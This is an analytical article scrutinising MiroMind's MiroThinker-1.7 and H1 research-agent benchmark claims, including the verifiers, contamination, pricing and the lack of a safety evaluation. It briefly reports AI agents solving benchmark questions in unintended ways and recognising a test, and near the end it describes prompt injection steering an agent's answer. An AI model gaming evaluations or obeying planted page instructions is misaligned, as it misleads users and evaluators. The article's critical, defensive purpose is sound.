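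The process score also depends on how much of its work each system shows. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusion may seem unsupported because a step is missing from the record. An agent would therefore lose marks if its company showed users only a summary of its search, even if the research was sound.

H1 scored 81.1 for factuality across the 70 text tasks, behind OpenAI's 83.3. A smaller share of the statements in H1's reports were labelled wrong (3.5%, compared with 4.2% for OpenAI), but H1 scored lower because the checker left a larger share of its statements unconfirmed. A reader who worries mainly about false statements might reasonably prefer H1.

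### Where the MiroEval lead comes from

MiroMind's role matters most in the choice of tasks. Ye and colleagues based 65 of the 100 on queries from closed testing of MiroMind's own research system. They removed private details and wrote new tasks with a similar mix of subjects and difficulty. The other 35 came from a language model that combined recent news with examples of user queries. The overall scores differ by source:

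| System | 35 tasks from news trends | 35 text tasks from MiroMind's testing | 30 tasks with attachments, also from its testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.3 | 74.2 | 70.2 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Deep Research | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 Research | 68.0 | 67.4 | 66.4 |

H1's whole lead over OpenAI comes from the tasks based on MiroMind's testing, where it is about three points ahead on average. OpenAI is ahead by 0.3 points on the rest. MiroMind may have improved its system using the same kinds of queries. Or H1 may be better at harder tasks, as the ones from MiroMind's testing seem to be, since nearly every system scored lower on them. Chance could also play a part because the groups are small.

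Ye and colleagues checked the grading by replacing the GPT judges with Gemini models. Scores rose by 13 to 17 points, but the order of the six systems they tried stayed the same. They also had five experts rank ten systems, and the experts chose the same top three as the benchmark. Agreement over all ten, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.91. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so the experts and the benchmark disagreed on the order of about two.

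However, the experts saw only five of the 100 tasks, and neither check tested whether the tasks suit MiroThinker. The results are good evidence that H1 and OpenAI's agent wrote better reports than the Gemini and Claude agents by these criteria, since both were well ahead in all three groups of tasks and in the earlier test of 50. They are weak evidence that H1 beats OpenAI's agent, because on quality and factuality alone, OpenAI's agent was three points ahead in the earlier test and H1 was 0.3 points ahead on MiroEval's text tasks.

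Companies often test their models on benchmarks they wrote themselves, as OpenAI did with BrowseComp and FrontierScience. For FrontierScience, however, OpenAI removed questions its own models could already answer, which put those models at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues describe no similar step for MiroThinker. Tasks based on queries from a rival's users would be a harder test of H1's lead.

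## What the experiments inside the technical report show

MiroMind attributes the improvement in MiroThinker-1.7 to better steps and H1's lead to verification. The technical report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, contains one experiment on each. The first compares two generations of the 30-billion-parameter model, and the second adds the local verifier to MiroThinker-1.7 on hard BrowseComp questions. How far each experiment supports MiroMind's explanation depends on what else changed between the two systems it compares.

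### Two generations of the small model

Bai and colleagues ran MiroThinker-1.5-30B and MiroThinker-1.7-mini on five benchmarks. On average, the newer model did 16.7% better and took 43.0% fewer rounds. On Humanity's Last Exam, it did 17.4% better with 61.6% fewer rounds.

These must be relative gains rather than points. MiroThinker-1.7-mini scored 36.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, so a gain of 17.4 points would put version 1.5 at 19.0, far below the 33.4 MiroMind had already reported for version 1.0 at the same size. A relative gain of 17.4% puts version 1.5 at about 31.0 (36.4 / 1.174). That is still below version 1.0, so part of the improvement on this test probably made up for an earlier loss.

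*LongSeeker* (2026), a paper about another search agent, lists both small models' scores on three of the other tests. The table shows them alongside those of the 235-billion-parameter models, which MiroMind left out of this experiment. The 31.0 is the estimate given above.

| Test | Small model, 1.5 → 1.7 | Relative gain | Large model, 1.5 → 1.7 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 56.1 → 67.9 | 21.0% | 69.8 → 74.0 | 6.0% |
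| BrowseComp-ZH | 66.8 → 72.3 | 8.2% | 71.5 → 75.3 | 5.3% |
| GAIA | 72.0 → 80.3 | 11.5% | 80.8 → 82.7 | 2.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 31.0 → 36.4 | 17.4% | 39.2 → 42.9 | 9.4% |

The small model improved by about 14.5% on average across these four tests, and the large model by about 5.8%. H1 is built on the large model, so the experiment overstates how much the new training helped MiroMind's main system. The large model had less room to improve, but the small one was also the only one to learn from a stronger model during preference training. Bai and colleagues say this worked better than standard preference training, but they don't say by how much.

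### What else changed between the versions

Bai and colleagues credit the gains to the new mid-training on single steps. The experiment held the number of parameters fixed, but MiroMind also changed the training questions and the reinforcement learning. In its model card, *MiroThinker 1.7 mini*, MiroMind credits an "enhanced post-training pipeline", a phrase that usually refers to the stages after mid-training.

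The older model may also have searched more than it needed to. In *Introducing MiroThinker 1.5*, MiroMind says it weakened the rewards for solving a problem in one go and encouraged the model to look for outside evidence and test its conclusions repeatedly. Reinforcement learning had already made version 1.0's searches longer. Scores rose by 8 to 10 points on average, but MiroMind admitted that some of the extra tool calls added little. Some of the 43% reduction could therefore come from reducing the extra searching that earlier training had encouraged.

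The test conditions also changed. For the two BrowseComp tests, MiroMind lowered the limit on a single attempt from 400 steps to 300. According to the model card for the older *MiroThinker v1.5 30B*, the company marked an answer wrong if the agent's tool results contained a canary string, a marker that benchmark authors add to their files to detect leaks. The card for 1.7-mini mentions only blocked websites. If MiroMind dropped the canary rule, the newer model had a slightly easier test.

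The step limit doesn't explain the 61.6% drop in rounds on Humanity's Last Exam, because it was 200 for both versions. Higher accuracy can explain only a small part of the drop. An agent that solves more questions may take fewer rounds because failed searches tend to run longer, but the share of wrong answers fell just from about 69% to 64%. Even if right answers took no rounds and wrong ones took as many as before, the average would fall by only 8%.

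So MiroThinker-1.7-mini almost certainly searches more briefly. Whether it uses less computation is unclear, because Bai and colleagues don't report how many tokens each round took. Mid-training may well explain much of the rise in scores. *REDSearcher* tested mid-training directly and found that it raised the average score by about 11% in relative terms. But that was a different agent, and *LongSeeker* shows that other methods can produce gains of this size. Its 30-billion-parameter agent, trained only by imitation and with a new way of managing its context, scored 61.5 on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, about five points above MiroThinker-1.5-30B.

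### The local verifier on 295 hard questions

For the second experiment, Bai and colleagues picked 295 BrowseComp questions that MiroThinker-1.7 "frequently fails". They then tested a version of H1 with only the local verifier.

| | MiroThinker-1.7 | With local verifier only |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 32.1% | 58.5% |
| Average steps, including restarts | 1,185.2 | 210.8 |

The 26.4-point gain is more than six times its standard error, so the particular choice of 295 questions is very unlikely to explain it. A bigger concern is that the way MiroMind chose them can produce regression to the mean, in which results picked for being unusually bad tend to be better the next time even if nothing has changed.

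Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting each of 590 questions right. It attempts them all three times, and a researcher keeps the questions it failed at least twice. That leaves about 295 questions, on which the agent scored 25% in those three runs. If it tries them again, it will score about 50%, so a researcher who added a verifier that had no effect before that run would still see the score double.

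This effect seems to explain much less of MiroMind's result. No whole number of right answers out of 295 gives 32.1% or 58.5%, so both scores must be averages over several runs. Three runs would fit, with 284 and 518 right answers out of 885. If MiroMind had used the same three baseline runs to choose questions that the agent failed at least twice, the baseline could not have scored above 33.3%. It would have reached 32.1% only if the agent had got nearly every question right exactly once, which is unlikely. MiroMind probably chose the questions using different runs or more of them, and either would reduce the role of luck. Still, it should have said how it chose them.

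The selection also hides any harm the verifier does on the 971 questions left out. MiroThinker-1.7 gets most of these right, so a verifier has less room to improve the results and could lead the agent to abandon a correct approach.

### Most of the saved steps come from avoided restarts

Bai and colleagues say the drop from 1,185 steps to 211 suggests that the local verifier makes each step more effective. But with a limit of 300 steps per attempt, MiroThinker-1.7's average of 1,185.2 steps is equivalent to

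1,185.2 / 300 = 3.95 full attempts.

On these questions, the baseline mostly ran out of steps and started over. With the local verifier, the average search fit within a single attempt.

An agent that used all 300 steps of its first attempt on every question and then answered would take 885 fewer steps than the baseline, which is 91% of the reported reduction of 974, even if its individual steps were no better. Only the other 89 steps of the reduction require a shorter search within that attempt. Avoiding restarts is still valuable, especially since accuracy rose at the same time, but the reduction would have been much smaller on questions that the baseline could answer in one attempt.

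It's also unclear what counts as a step. Local verification might involve trying several actions before choosing one, or a separate check by a language model. Bai and colleagues don't say whether the total of 210.8 steps includes this work. If each step with the verifier took 5.6 times as much computation as an ordinary one, there would be no saving in computation. A count of tokens per question would show whether there was one.

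### How much of H1's gain the local verifier explains

H1 scored 88.2 on BrowseComp, 14.2 points above MiroThinker-1.7. The hard questions make up 295 of the benchmark's 1,266, so the local verifier's gain on them adds

26.4 × 295 / 1,266 = 6.2 points

to the score on the whole benchmark. H1's larger compute budget, 64× instead of the default 16×, added another 2.3 points. If these two gains don't overlap, the total breaks down like this:

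| Source of the gain | Points | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local verifier on the 295 hard questions | 6.2 | 78 |
| Budget raised from 16× to 64× | 2.3 | 29 |
| Not explained by a published experiment | 5.7 | 73 |
| Total | 14.2 | 180 |

The unexplained part could come from the local verifier's effect on the other 971 questions, from the global verifier, or from extra computation within the 16× budget. MiroThinker-1.7 got about 129 of those 971 questions wrong. On the hard questions, the local verifier removed 39% of the errors. If it removed the same share on the other 971 without changing any right answers to wrong ones, it would add another four points, for a total of about ten, but its total could be below six if it did change some.

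Bai and colleagues blur this by using the same 14.2-point gain twice. They first contrast it with the 26.4-point gain to argue that the local verifier is particularly effective on hard problems. But the 14.2-point gain comes from the complete H1 system, and the gain on the full benchmark had to be smaller than 26.4 points anyway, because MiroThinker-1.7 already scored 74.0 there, which left room for at most 26.0 more.

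Bai and colleagues then list the 14.2 points among the gains from the global verifier, along with 8.3 points on SEAL-0, 7.5 on FrontierScience-Olympiad and 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. Each figure is H1's score minus MiroThinker-1.7's. They report no run with the global verifier alone, so none of these gains can be credited to it specifically.

A better experiment would test the agent on all 1,266 questions with no verifiers, with each verifier alone, and with both. It would show whether the verifiers correct the same mistakes. If they do, their separate gains would add up to more than the gain from using both.

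### The comparisons MiroMind left out

Even those four versions couldn't show whether verification is the best use of H1's extra computation. That would take a few more baselines.

| Missing baseline | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among several attempts | The benefit of checking answers from the benefit of trying more than once |
| The same computation spent on searching alone | Better use of computation from more computation |
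| Another company's model as the checker | The method of checking from the checker's own blind spots |
| Prompts to explore further, with no checks | Wider exploration from recognising mistakes |

Studies of other research agents have included several of these, and their results suggest that simple baselines can be strong. Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had five models attempt each question eight times, using up to 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. They compared a majority vote with a method that gives more weight to answers whose wording matches the agent's sources. The weight of attempt i is

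w_i = max_d |T(P_i) ∩ T(d)| / |T(P_i)|

where P_i is the text of the final answer, d is one of the documents the agent retrieved, and T(·) is the set of words in a text. If an answer contains 40 different words and 36 of them appear in one document, its weight is 0.9. Suppose three attempts name the wrong bridge with weights of 0.4, and two name the right one with weights of 0.9. A majority vote picks the wrong bridge by three to two, but the weighted vote picks the right one by 1.8 to 1.2. Names and numbers do most of the work, since common words turn up everywhere. The method needs no verifier and no extra calls to a language model.

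These are the results on BrowseComp:

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Weighted vote | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 57.8 | 72.6 | 78.9 | 92.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.0 | 52.8 | 58.5 | 73.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 41.2 | 52.0 | 54.0 | 68.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 37.1 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 59.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 41.3 |

On average, the majority vote added 10.9 points and the weighted vote 16.5. H1's 14.2-point gain falls between the two, but it is more impressive because MiroThinker-1.7 started from a higher score. H1 removed about 55% of its base model's errors. For GLM-5.1, the strongest model in the table, the majority vote removed 35% and the weighted vote 50%.

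If voting removed the same shares of MiroThinker-1.7's errors, a majority vote would raise its score to about 83 and a weighted vote to about 87. H1's verifiers would then add about five points more than a majority vote and one point more than a weighted vote. This rough guess may overstate the benefit of voting, since MiroThinker-1.7's remaining errors are probably on harder questions, but it indicates how much of H1's gain might be available without any verifier.

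Voting doesn't always work this well. Zhao and colleagues gave several methods the same four searches and measured average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2 | 71.3 |
| Majority vote | 60.1 | 73.1 |
| Model reads all four answers and writes a final one | 66.3 | 76.8 |
| Model checks every condition in the question | 67.4 | 76.9 |

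The majority vote barely helped because the right answer often appeared in only one or two attempts. For GPT-5-mini, checking every condition beat a single attempt by 8.2 points, but it beat the simpler method of having the model read all the answers and combine them by only 1.1. For Gemini-3-flash, the gain over combining the answers was 0.1. MiroMind compared H1 only with the equivalent of a single attempt (the first row), a comparison that favors any method that uses several attempts. In this study, though, checking also took less computation than combining the answers, since it could stop as soon as an answer met every condition.

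The evidence favours MiroMind's approach when computation is equal. Zeng and colleagues found that both Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 gained more from a verifier than from extra searching. Kimi K2 scored about 10% with a vote among eight attempts. More attempts raised its score to 15.2% with about 370 extra calls, while a verifier raised it to 18% with about 77 extra calls.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and in that comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the same model did both the searching and the checking, so H1 could gain a lot from checking its own work. It might gain even more from a different checker, as Tongyi DeepResearch did when GLM-4.5 checked its answers. MiroMind could test this by giving H1's evidence to another company's model and comparing its choices with H1's.

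All of these methods choose among finished answers, so they are closer to H1's global verifier than to the local one. The closest comparison for the local verifier is an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who told agents to keep searching and consider alternatives after they had given an answer. One such prompt raised GLM-4.5's score from 19% to 27%, and several such prompts raised Qwen3's from 8% to 18%, although pushing the agents too far eventually made them perform worse. These gains came without a separate verifier judging the first answer, so wider exploration may also explain part of the local verifier's gain. But GLM-4.5's tool use more than doubled, whereas H1's steps fell. If MiroMind's step count includes the verifier's own work, its method does something that prompting an agent to search longer does not.

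## What outside tests and benchmark audits add

H1's benchmark scores measure research skill only if H1 had to do research to get them. An agent that searches the web during a public test may find a page listing the questions and answers, or its underlying model may have read such a page in training. Researchers call both problems contamination. A related problem is that a model may already know the answer to a question it has never seen.

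If the bridge question were part of BrowseComp, an agent that searched for its exact wording could find a page with "Varn Bridge" printed below the question. A model trained on a history of Baltic railways might guess the bridge at once and use the web only to confirm it. Blocking websites can keep an agent from finding the posted answer, but it can't prevent a model from guessing from what it learned in training.

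### Finding the answers during a search

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent finds leaked answers. It mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of mostly medical questions. The share of questions for which the agent opened a page with both the question and its answer ranged from about 1% to 24%. The share was highest for MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions that many revision sites and forums have copied. When the agent found a leaked answer to a MedMCQA question, it was right about 98% of the time, compared with 87% on the whole set.

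One of the six sets had 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark MiroMind also used to test H1. The study's headline figure, that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%, seems to come from this set. The agent got 24.8% of all 149 questions right, but only 20.8% of the 77 for which no benchmark-related site appeared in its search results. The other 72 questions may have been easier, and the gap between its scores on those and on the 77 is only about 1.2 standard errors. The detector found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying them could have added two points at most.

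The study didn't cover BrowseComp, but Anthropic's corrections to its own scores give a rough idea of the problem there. After improving its check for cheating, Anthropic found 11 more questions that its team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and their score fell from 86.81 to 86.57. Anthropic also found 11 more cases for a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. Those agents got only five right on the rerun, and their score fell from 82.62 to 82.07. Anthropic separately reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp as a test.

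These counts leave out anything the first check had already caught, so the total was probably higher. They are still small compared with H1's lead of about 29 questions over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leaks could explain that lead only if they gave H1 about 29 more right answers than they gave Gemini. That seems unlikely, but MiroMind has not published a count like Anthropic's.

### What a blocklist can stop

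MiroMind blocks websites known to host benchmark answers, such as dataset pages on Hugging Face. Bai and colleagues say that the company blocks new sources as soon as it finds them, and that the block applies to every tool. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to download a blocked page with its code tools.

This matters particularly for FrontierScience. Wang, Lin and colleagues posted its public questions on Hugging Face. MiroMind compared H1 with scores from OpenAI, which tested the other systems without web browsing. H1 could search, so it was the only system in the comparison that could have found the answers during the test. Blocking Hugging Face removes the most obvious way to find them.

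A blocklist works only against sites that someone has already found. In one example from Yongjie Wang and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch took an answer from Chegg, a homework-help site. Some sites, such as GitHub, host both leaked answers and much useful material, so blocking them completely would make the agent worse at real research. Adding a site to the list after a run doesn't correct that run's results. Anthropic reran the affected questions, but Bai and colleagues don't say whether MiroMind did the same, or whether anyone searched H1's trajectories for leaks.

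*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that contamination comes in at least five forms and that keeping the test questions private solves only one of them. It also points out that a benchmark's makers can't certify in advance that a later run will be clean. The company that publishes a score is best placed to disclose any problem, because it has the records. None of the documents the paper reviewed dealt with all five forms, and only 13% reported how much effort a model could spend on the test. These figures are rough, since two people who applied the paper's scoring rules independently often disagreed, but the figures suggest that MiroMind's incomplete disclosure is normal for the industry.

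Blocking also doesn't stop test scores from influencing a company's training decisions. During reinforcement learning, MiroMind tracked MiroThinker-1.7-mini on "BrowseComp-200", 200 hard questions it had picked from BrowseComp. Tracking the score doesn't teach the model any answers, but if MiroMind used it to decide when to stop training, it would tend to stop when the score was high partly by chance. The effect is probably small. A lucky gain of four points on the 200 questions would be eight right answers, or 0.6 points on the full benchmark. MiroMind could have avoided the issue by tracking questions from a different source.

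### Answering from memory

Some models can answer many BrowseComp questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests in which models had no tools and four attempts at each question. Two Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.6, were right at least once on 44.5% of BrowseComp questions and 62.0% of BrowseComp-ZH questions, respectively.

Counting a question as solved if any of four guesses is right is generous, because a model working from memory has no way to check which guess is right. H1's global verifier, however, compares candidate answers against evidence, so it could pick the right one from a set of remembered guesses and score well without much discovery. A user who wants a correct answer may not care where it came from, but this ability would help little with facts that appeared after the model's training.

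The same researchers also let agents search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed all the evidence for the right answers. The average score fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% that the same models got with no tools. The researchers take this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. The result can also be read more favourably, because an agent that drops a guess when it finds no support is doing roughly what MiroMind wants H1 to do. But in a related test where searches did return supporting evidence, none of the models used even a third of it.

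To measure searching without this help from memory, the researchers had people write 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. Human searchers solved 31% of these questions and 30% of a BrowseComp sample, so the two tests are about equally hard for people. The models scored below 2% from memory. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp results.

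MiroThinker was not among the 11 models, so it's unclear how much of its score depends on memory. Its size doesn't settle the question, since MiniMax M2.5 has almost the same number of parameters as MiroThinker-1.7. Anyone with the hardware could check this by running the open model on BrowseComp with its tools switched off.

### The American rivals on shared software

*LiveBrowseComp* also reports scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the three rivals in MiroMind's headline claim, with every model using the same agent software and tools. The first column below gives the score each maker reported for its own model, and the other columns give the results on the shared software.

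| Model | BrowseComp, maker's score | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | 67.0 | 74.8 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 78.2 | 41.4 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 41.5 |

GPT-5.4 lost about 11 points on the shared software and Gemini lost 19, which reversed their ranking. The shared software had no way to shorten or reset a long history, which probably explains much of the loss. These losses are far larger than H1's 2.3-point lead over Gemini, so a small gap between two companies' scores is weak evidence of a difference between the models themselves.

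The Chinese results help fill a gap in MiroMind's evidence, because its table has no BrowseComp-ZH scores for GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Both models scored about nine points below H1's 84.4, but H1 had MiroMind's own software and a large compute budget. If their makers' software helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini as much in Chinese as it did in English, GPT-5.4 would score about 86, roughly level with H1, and Gemini would score about 94, well ahead of both.

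These scores call for some caution because the researchers may have copied some of the older results instead of running the tests again. Seed 2.0's BrowseComp score is identical to ByteDance's published figure, and the BrowseComp-ZH score for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, matches the one in MiroMind's table. The scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini almost certainly come from new runs, because they differ so much from the makers' figures.

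### Fresh runs and copied scores

Several later papers include MiroThinker's scores, but a score copied from MiroMind adds no new evidence. For example, the search-agent paper *LongSeeker* gives three scores for MiroThinker-1.7-mini that match MiroMind's figures to the decimal. A new run would almost never match all three exactly, because the model's choices and the web search results vary.

The fresh runs that exist come from MiroMind. One set is in *MiroEval*, the company's test of research reports. Another seems to be in *Argus*, a paper by Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), who also work at MiroMind. Its system sends out one or more searching agents, while a second model keeps a map of the evidence and orders new searches to fill the gaps. *Argus* takes its rivals' scores from official reports where possible and the rest from its own runs, which used only search and page-reading tools.

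MiroThinker-1.7's score of 8.8 on the Research part of FrontierScience probably comes from one of these runs. Bai and colleagues give no Research score, and Wizwand's entries for Argus on that test match the gain Zhang and colleagues describe. If so, the low score comes from MiroMind itself, not an outside tester, and the agent had to work without its code tools.

Zhang and colleagues, who are MiroMind researchers, oddly leave H1 out of their comparison with Argus. They claim the best results on BrowseComp-ZH (83.4) and SEAL-0 (56.2), but H1 had already scored 84.4 and 61.3 on those tests. They also claim that Argus, with 86.2 on BrowseComp, beats every proprietary agent they tested, but this is true only because they left H1 out.

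Outsiders could test MiroThinker-1.7, but three runs of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions would take some 760,000 tool calls, at about 200 per question. A sample of 200 questions would take far fewer calls, but its standard error would be about three points, so it could reveal only a large error in MiroMind's score of 74.0. H1 is harder to test because its weights are closed, so an outsider would have to rely on whatever access MiroMind provides. None of the later papers and public score lists mentioned here refers to an independent run of either system, though one may exist elsewhere.

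### How long H1's lead lasted

H1 never had the highest published BrowseComp score, because GPT-5.4 Pro was already ahead when H1 came out. Excluding OpenAI's Pro versions and teams of agents, H1 led for about four months, until GPT-5.6 Sol passed it on 9 July. Claude Mythos 5 had come within 0.2 points in June. The scores and most of the dates below come from Steel.dev, which collects published results.

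| Date in 2026 | System | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 89.3 |
| 11 March | MiroThinker-H1 | 88.2 |
| April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1 |
| June | Claude Mythos 5, single agent | 88.0 |
| June | Claude Mythos 5, team of agents | 93.3 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents | 92.2 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 91.2 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 |

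In October, Steel.dev ranked H1 eighth of 104 systems, still ahead of every Google model on its list. Later that month, Moonshot AI reported a score of 92.1 for a new model, according to LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page. H1 also seems to have a successor. On GitHub, ApodexAI lists H1's BrowseComp score and release date under the name Apodex-0.7-H. FriendliAI, a hosting company, lists a score of 90.3 for a later model, Apodex-1.0-H.

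Open models have caught up too. Kimi K3 has downloadable weights and scored three points more than H1, although it is about twelve times the size of MiroThinker-1.7. AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, scored 84.0 in September, ten points more than MiroThinker-1.7, which is almost nine times as large.

BrowseComp no longer separates the leading systems well. The six highest scores on Steel.dev's list run from 90.1 to 92.2, and the gap between first and sixth is less than two standard errors. Different tests of the same model can also give scores up to a point apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87.4, while Steel.dev lists 88.0 from another company's test. For Claude Mythos Preview, R&D World (2026) lists 87.9 and Steel.dev 86.9.

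MiroMind's progress on BrowseComp-ZH seems to have stalled. Apodex-1.0-H scored 84.1, slightly less than H1, though it did better than H1 in English. The remaining questions may be very hard, or some of the reference answers may be wrong or ambiguous. H1 missed about 45 of the 289 questions, few enough for a team of Chinese speakers to check by hand. Faulty answers could also affect the ranking, since H1 led Seed-2.0-Pro by only about six questions.

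Newer tests address different parts of the problem. *BrowseComp-Plus* makes comparisons fairer by using a fixed set of documents, but models can still answer from memory. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses three AI agents to write new questions from fresh information, so it is cheaper to update than LiveBrowseComp, which uses human-written questions. Scores on LiveBrowseComp have plenty of room to improve, but the four models in the table above are within about three points of each other, too close for 335 questions to rank them reliably.

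### FrontierScience since the release

The new evidence on FrontierScience is mixed for MiroMind. On the Olympiad part, Wizwand's *Scientific olympiad problem solving on FrontierScience Olympiad* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 73, both below H1's 79.0. MiroMind's table lacked both scores. They probably also come from the Argus paper, so they aren't independent of MiroMind, and H1's lead over Gemini is only about two questions out of 100. Argus scored 80.0 in May, one point more than H1.

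The Research part is a bigger problem for the headline claim. The OpenAI announcement that MiroMind cites for GPT-5.4's BrowseComp score also gives FrontierScience Research scores of 33.0 for GPT-5.4 and 36.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro. To beat those scores on the 60 public problems, H1 would have to solve at least 20 and 23 respectively, compared with about five for MiroThinker-1.7. MiroMind therefore had a current rival's score available when it claimed to lead on this part, but left it out of its technical report.

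Systems can still improve a lot on the Research part of FrontierScience, but it has only 60 public problems, so each one solved is worth 1.7 points. It may also be losing its place as a standard comparison. OpenAI's September results tables for GPT-6 Astra include several other science tests but not FrontierScience, which OpenAI created less than a year earlier.

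## The public service, its published forecasts and the company since the release

MiroMind's online service stops each query after 100 tool calls, a much tighter limit than in the company's BrowseComp tests, which allowed 300 steps per attempt and up to five restarts. MiroMind says in its model card that the 100-call limit keeps the service fast and stable. It also warns that the service isn't meant for BrowseComp, where its agent typically needs more than 200 calls.

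Most users will rarely notice the 100-call limit. On GAIA, the three open-weight models that Zeng, He and colleagues tested averaged between 6 and 17 calls per question. The limit matters for the long searches behind MiroMind's headline claim. On the 295 hard BrowseComp questions, MiroThinker-1.7 averaged 211 steps even with H1's local verifier, so the limit would have cut many of those searches short. MiroMind has not published a score for any of its systems at 100 calls.

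Users of the website pay in credits. According to MiroMind's *Credit Pricing* page, the company sorts each request into one of three tiers by how many tokens and tool calls it uses.

| Request | Standard mode | Pro mode |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 credits | 200 credits |
| Medium | 300 credits | 600 credits |
| Complex | 800 credits | 1,600 credits |

Everyone gets 100 free credits a day, enough for one simple question in Standard mode. A complex question in Pro mode uses 16 days' worth of free credits.

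MiroMind doesn't say which model runs in either mode. Pro could be H1, or it could be MiroThinker-1.7 with a larger budget, and users can't tell which one produced an answer. The difference matters because MiroMind promises a better experience than OpenAI's Deep Research in its model card. MiroThinker-1.7 finished behind OpenAI's agent in both of MiroMind's own tests of research reports, while H1 finished ahead in one.

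### What developers can buy

MiroMind does not sell H1 to developers. In June 2026, its *Pricing & Billing* page listed only the two models that anyone can download.

| | MiroThinker-1.7 | MiroThinker-1.7-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Million input tokens | $4 | $1.25 |
| Million output tokens | $25 | $10 |
| Each page the agent fetches | $0.05 | $0.05 |

Searches that return only links are free, and the token prices include use of the code tools. MiroMind calls MiroThinker-1.7 the "flagship deep research model" on its *Chat Completions API* page, but gives that rank to H1 in the release post.

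These prices are for the whole agent, so the bill includes tokens that the user never sees. Suppose MiroThinker-1.7 takes 100 steps on a question, fetches 50 pages and writes 500 tokens per step. The fetches would cost $2.50 and the output $1.25. The input cost is less certain because it depends on whether MiroMind charges for the context every time the model rereads it, which happens at each step. If it does, and the context averages 30,000 tokens, the input would come to 3 million tokens and cost $12. If MiroMind charges for each token only once, and each step adds about 1,000 new ones, the input would cost 40 cents. The whole question would cost about $16 in the first case and about $4 in the second.

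Per token, MiroThinker-1.7 costs at least 60% more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did at launch. Which model is cheaper per question also depends on how many tokens each uses, and MiroMind hasn't published that figure.

An outsider could use the developer interface to check the open model's scores, but not H1's. This wouldn't require buying graphics processors, but the page-fetch fees alone would come to about $19,000 for three runs of BrowseComp, if half of the roughly 760,000 tool calls are page fetches. This estimate assumes the interface allows searches that long.

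MiroMind also made its systems harder to tell apart when it revised the release post. The later version renames H1 "MiroMind 1.7-H1" and lists it as one of the company's "open-source models", where the original had listed MiroThinker-1.7-mini. This looks like an editing mistake, since MiroMind has not published H1's weights.

### No published safety evaluation

The technical report, release post and model card include no safety evaluation, and no outside group seems to have published one.

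Research agents read web pages written by strangers, which exposes them to a risk that chatbots without tools do not face. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could hide an instruction in a page to recommend a certain product, and the agent might follow it. MiroMind's agents run code on an isolated computer, which helps protect the user's own machine but does not stop a planted instruction from changing the answer. H1's verifiers might detect the problem, or the same page might mislead them too.

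A safety evaluation would also test whether the agent helps people who want to do harm, for instance by collecting scattered information about a dangerous chemical. This is a particular concern with open models such as MiroThinker-1.7, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing such requests.

Other researchers can run both kinds of test on MiroThinker-1.7. They can't test H1 this way without MiroMind's help, and its verifiers might make it safer or less safe than the open model. Anthropic published safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a system card when it released the model. MiroMind markets its technology for healthcare, finance and law, so its customers have good reason to ask it to publish similar tests.

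### Three successful forecasts

MiroMind's release post, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, presents three forecasts that came true.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will win the 2026 Super Bowl? | 6 January | Seattle Seahawks | The Seahawks won on 8 February |
| Who will dominate the 2026 Grammy Awards? | 8 January | Kendrick Lamar | Lamar won five awards on 1 February |
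| What will gold cost on 25 February? | 10 February | $5,185 an ounce | About $5,181 |

The gold forecast looks the most impressive. It was within $4, or 0.08%, of the price that *Fortune* quoted. (It was 0.4% off the settlement price of gold futures, $5,206.40.) Gold cost about $5,040 when the agent answered, so simply predicting no change would have missed by about 2.7%.

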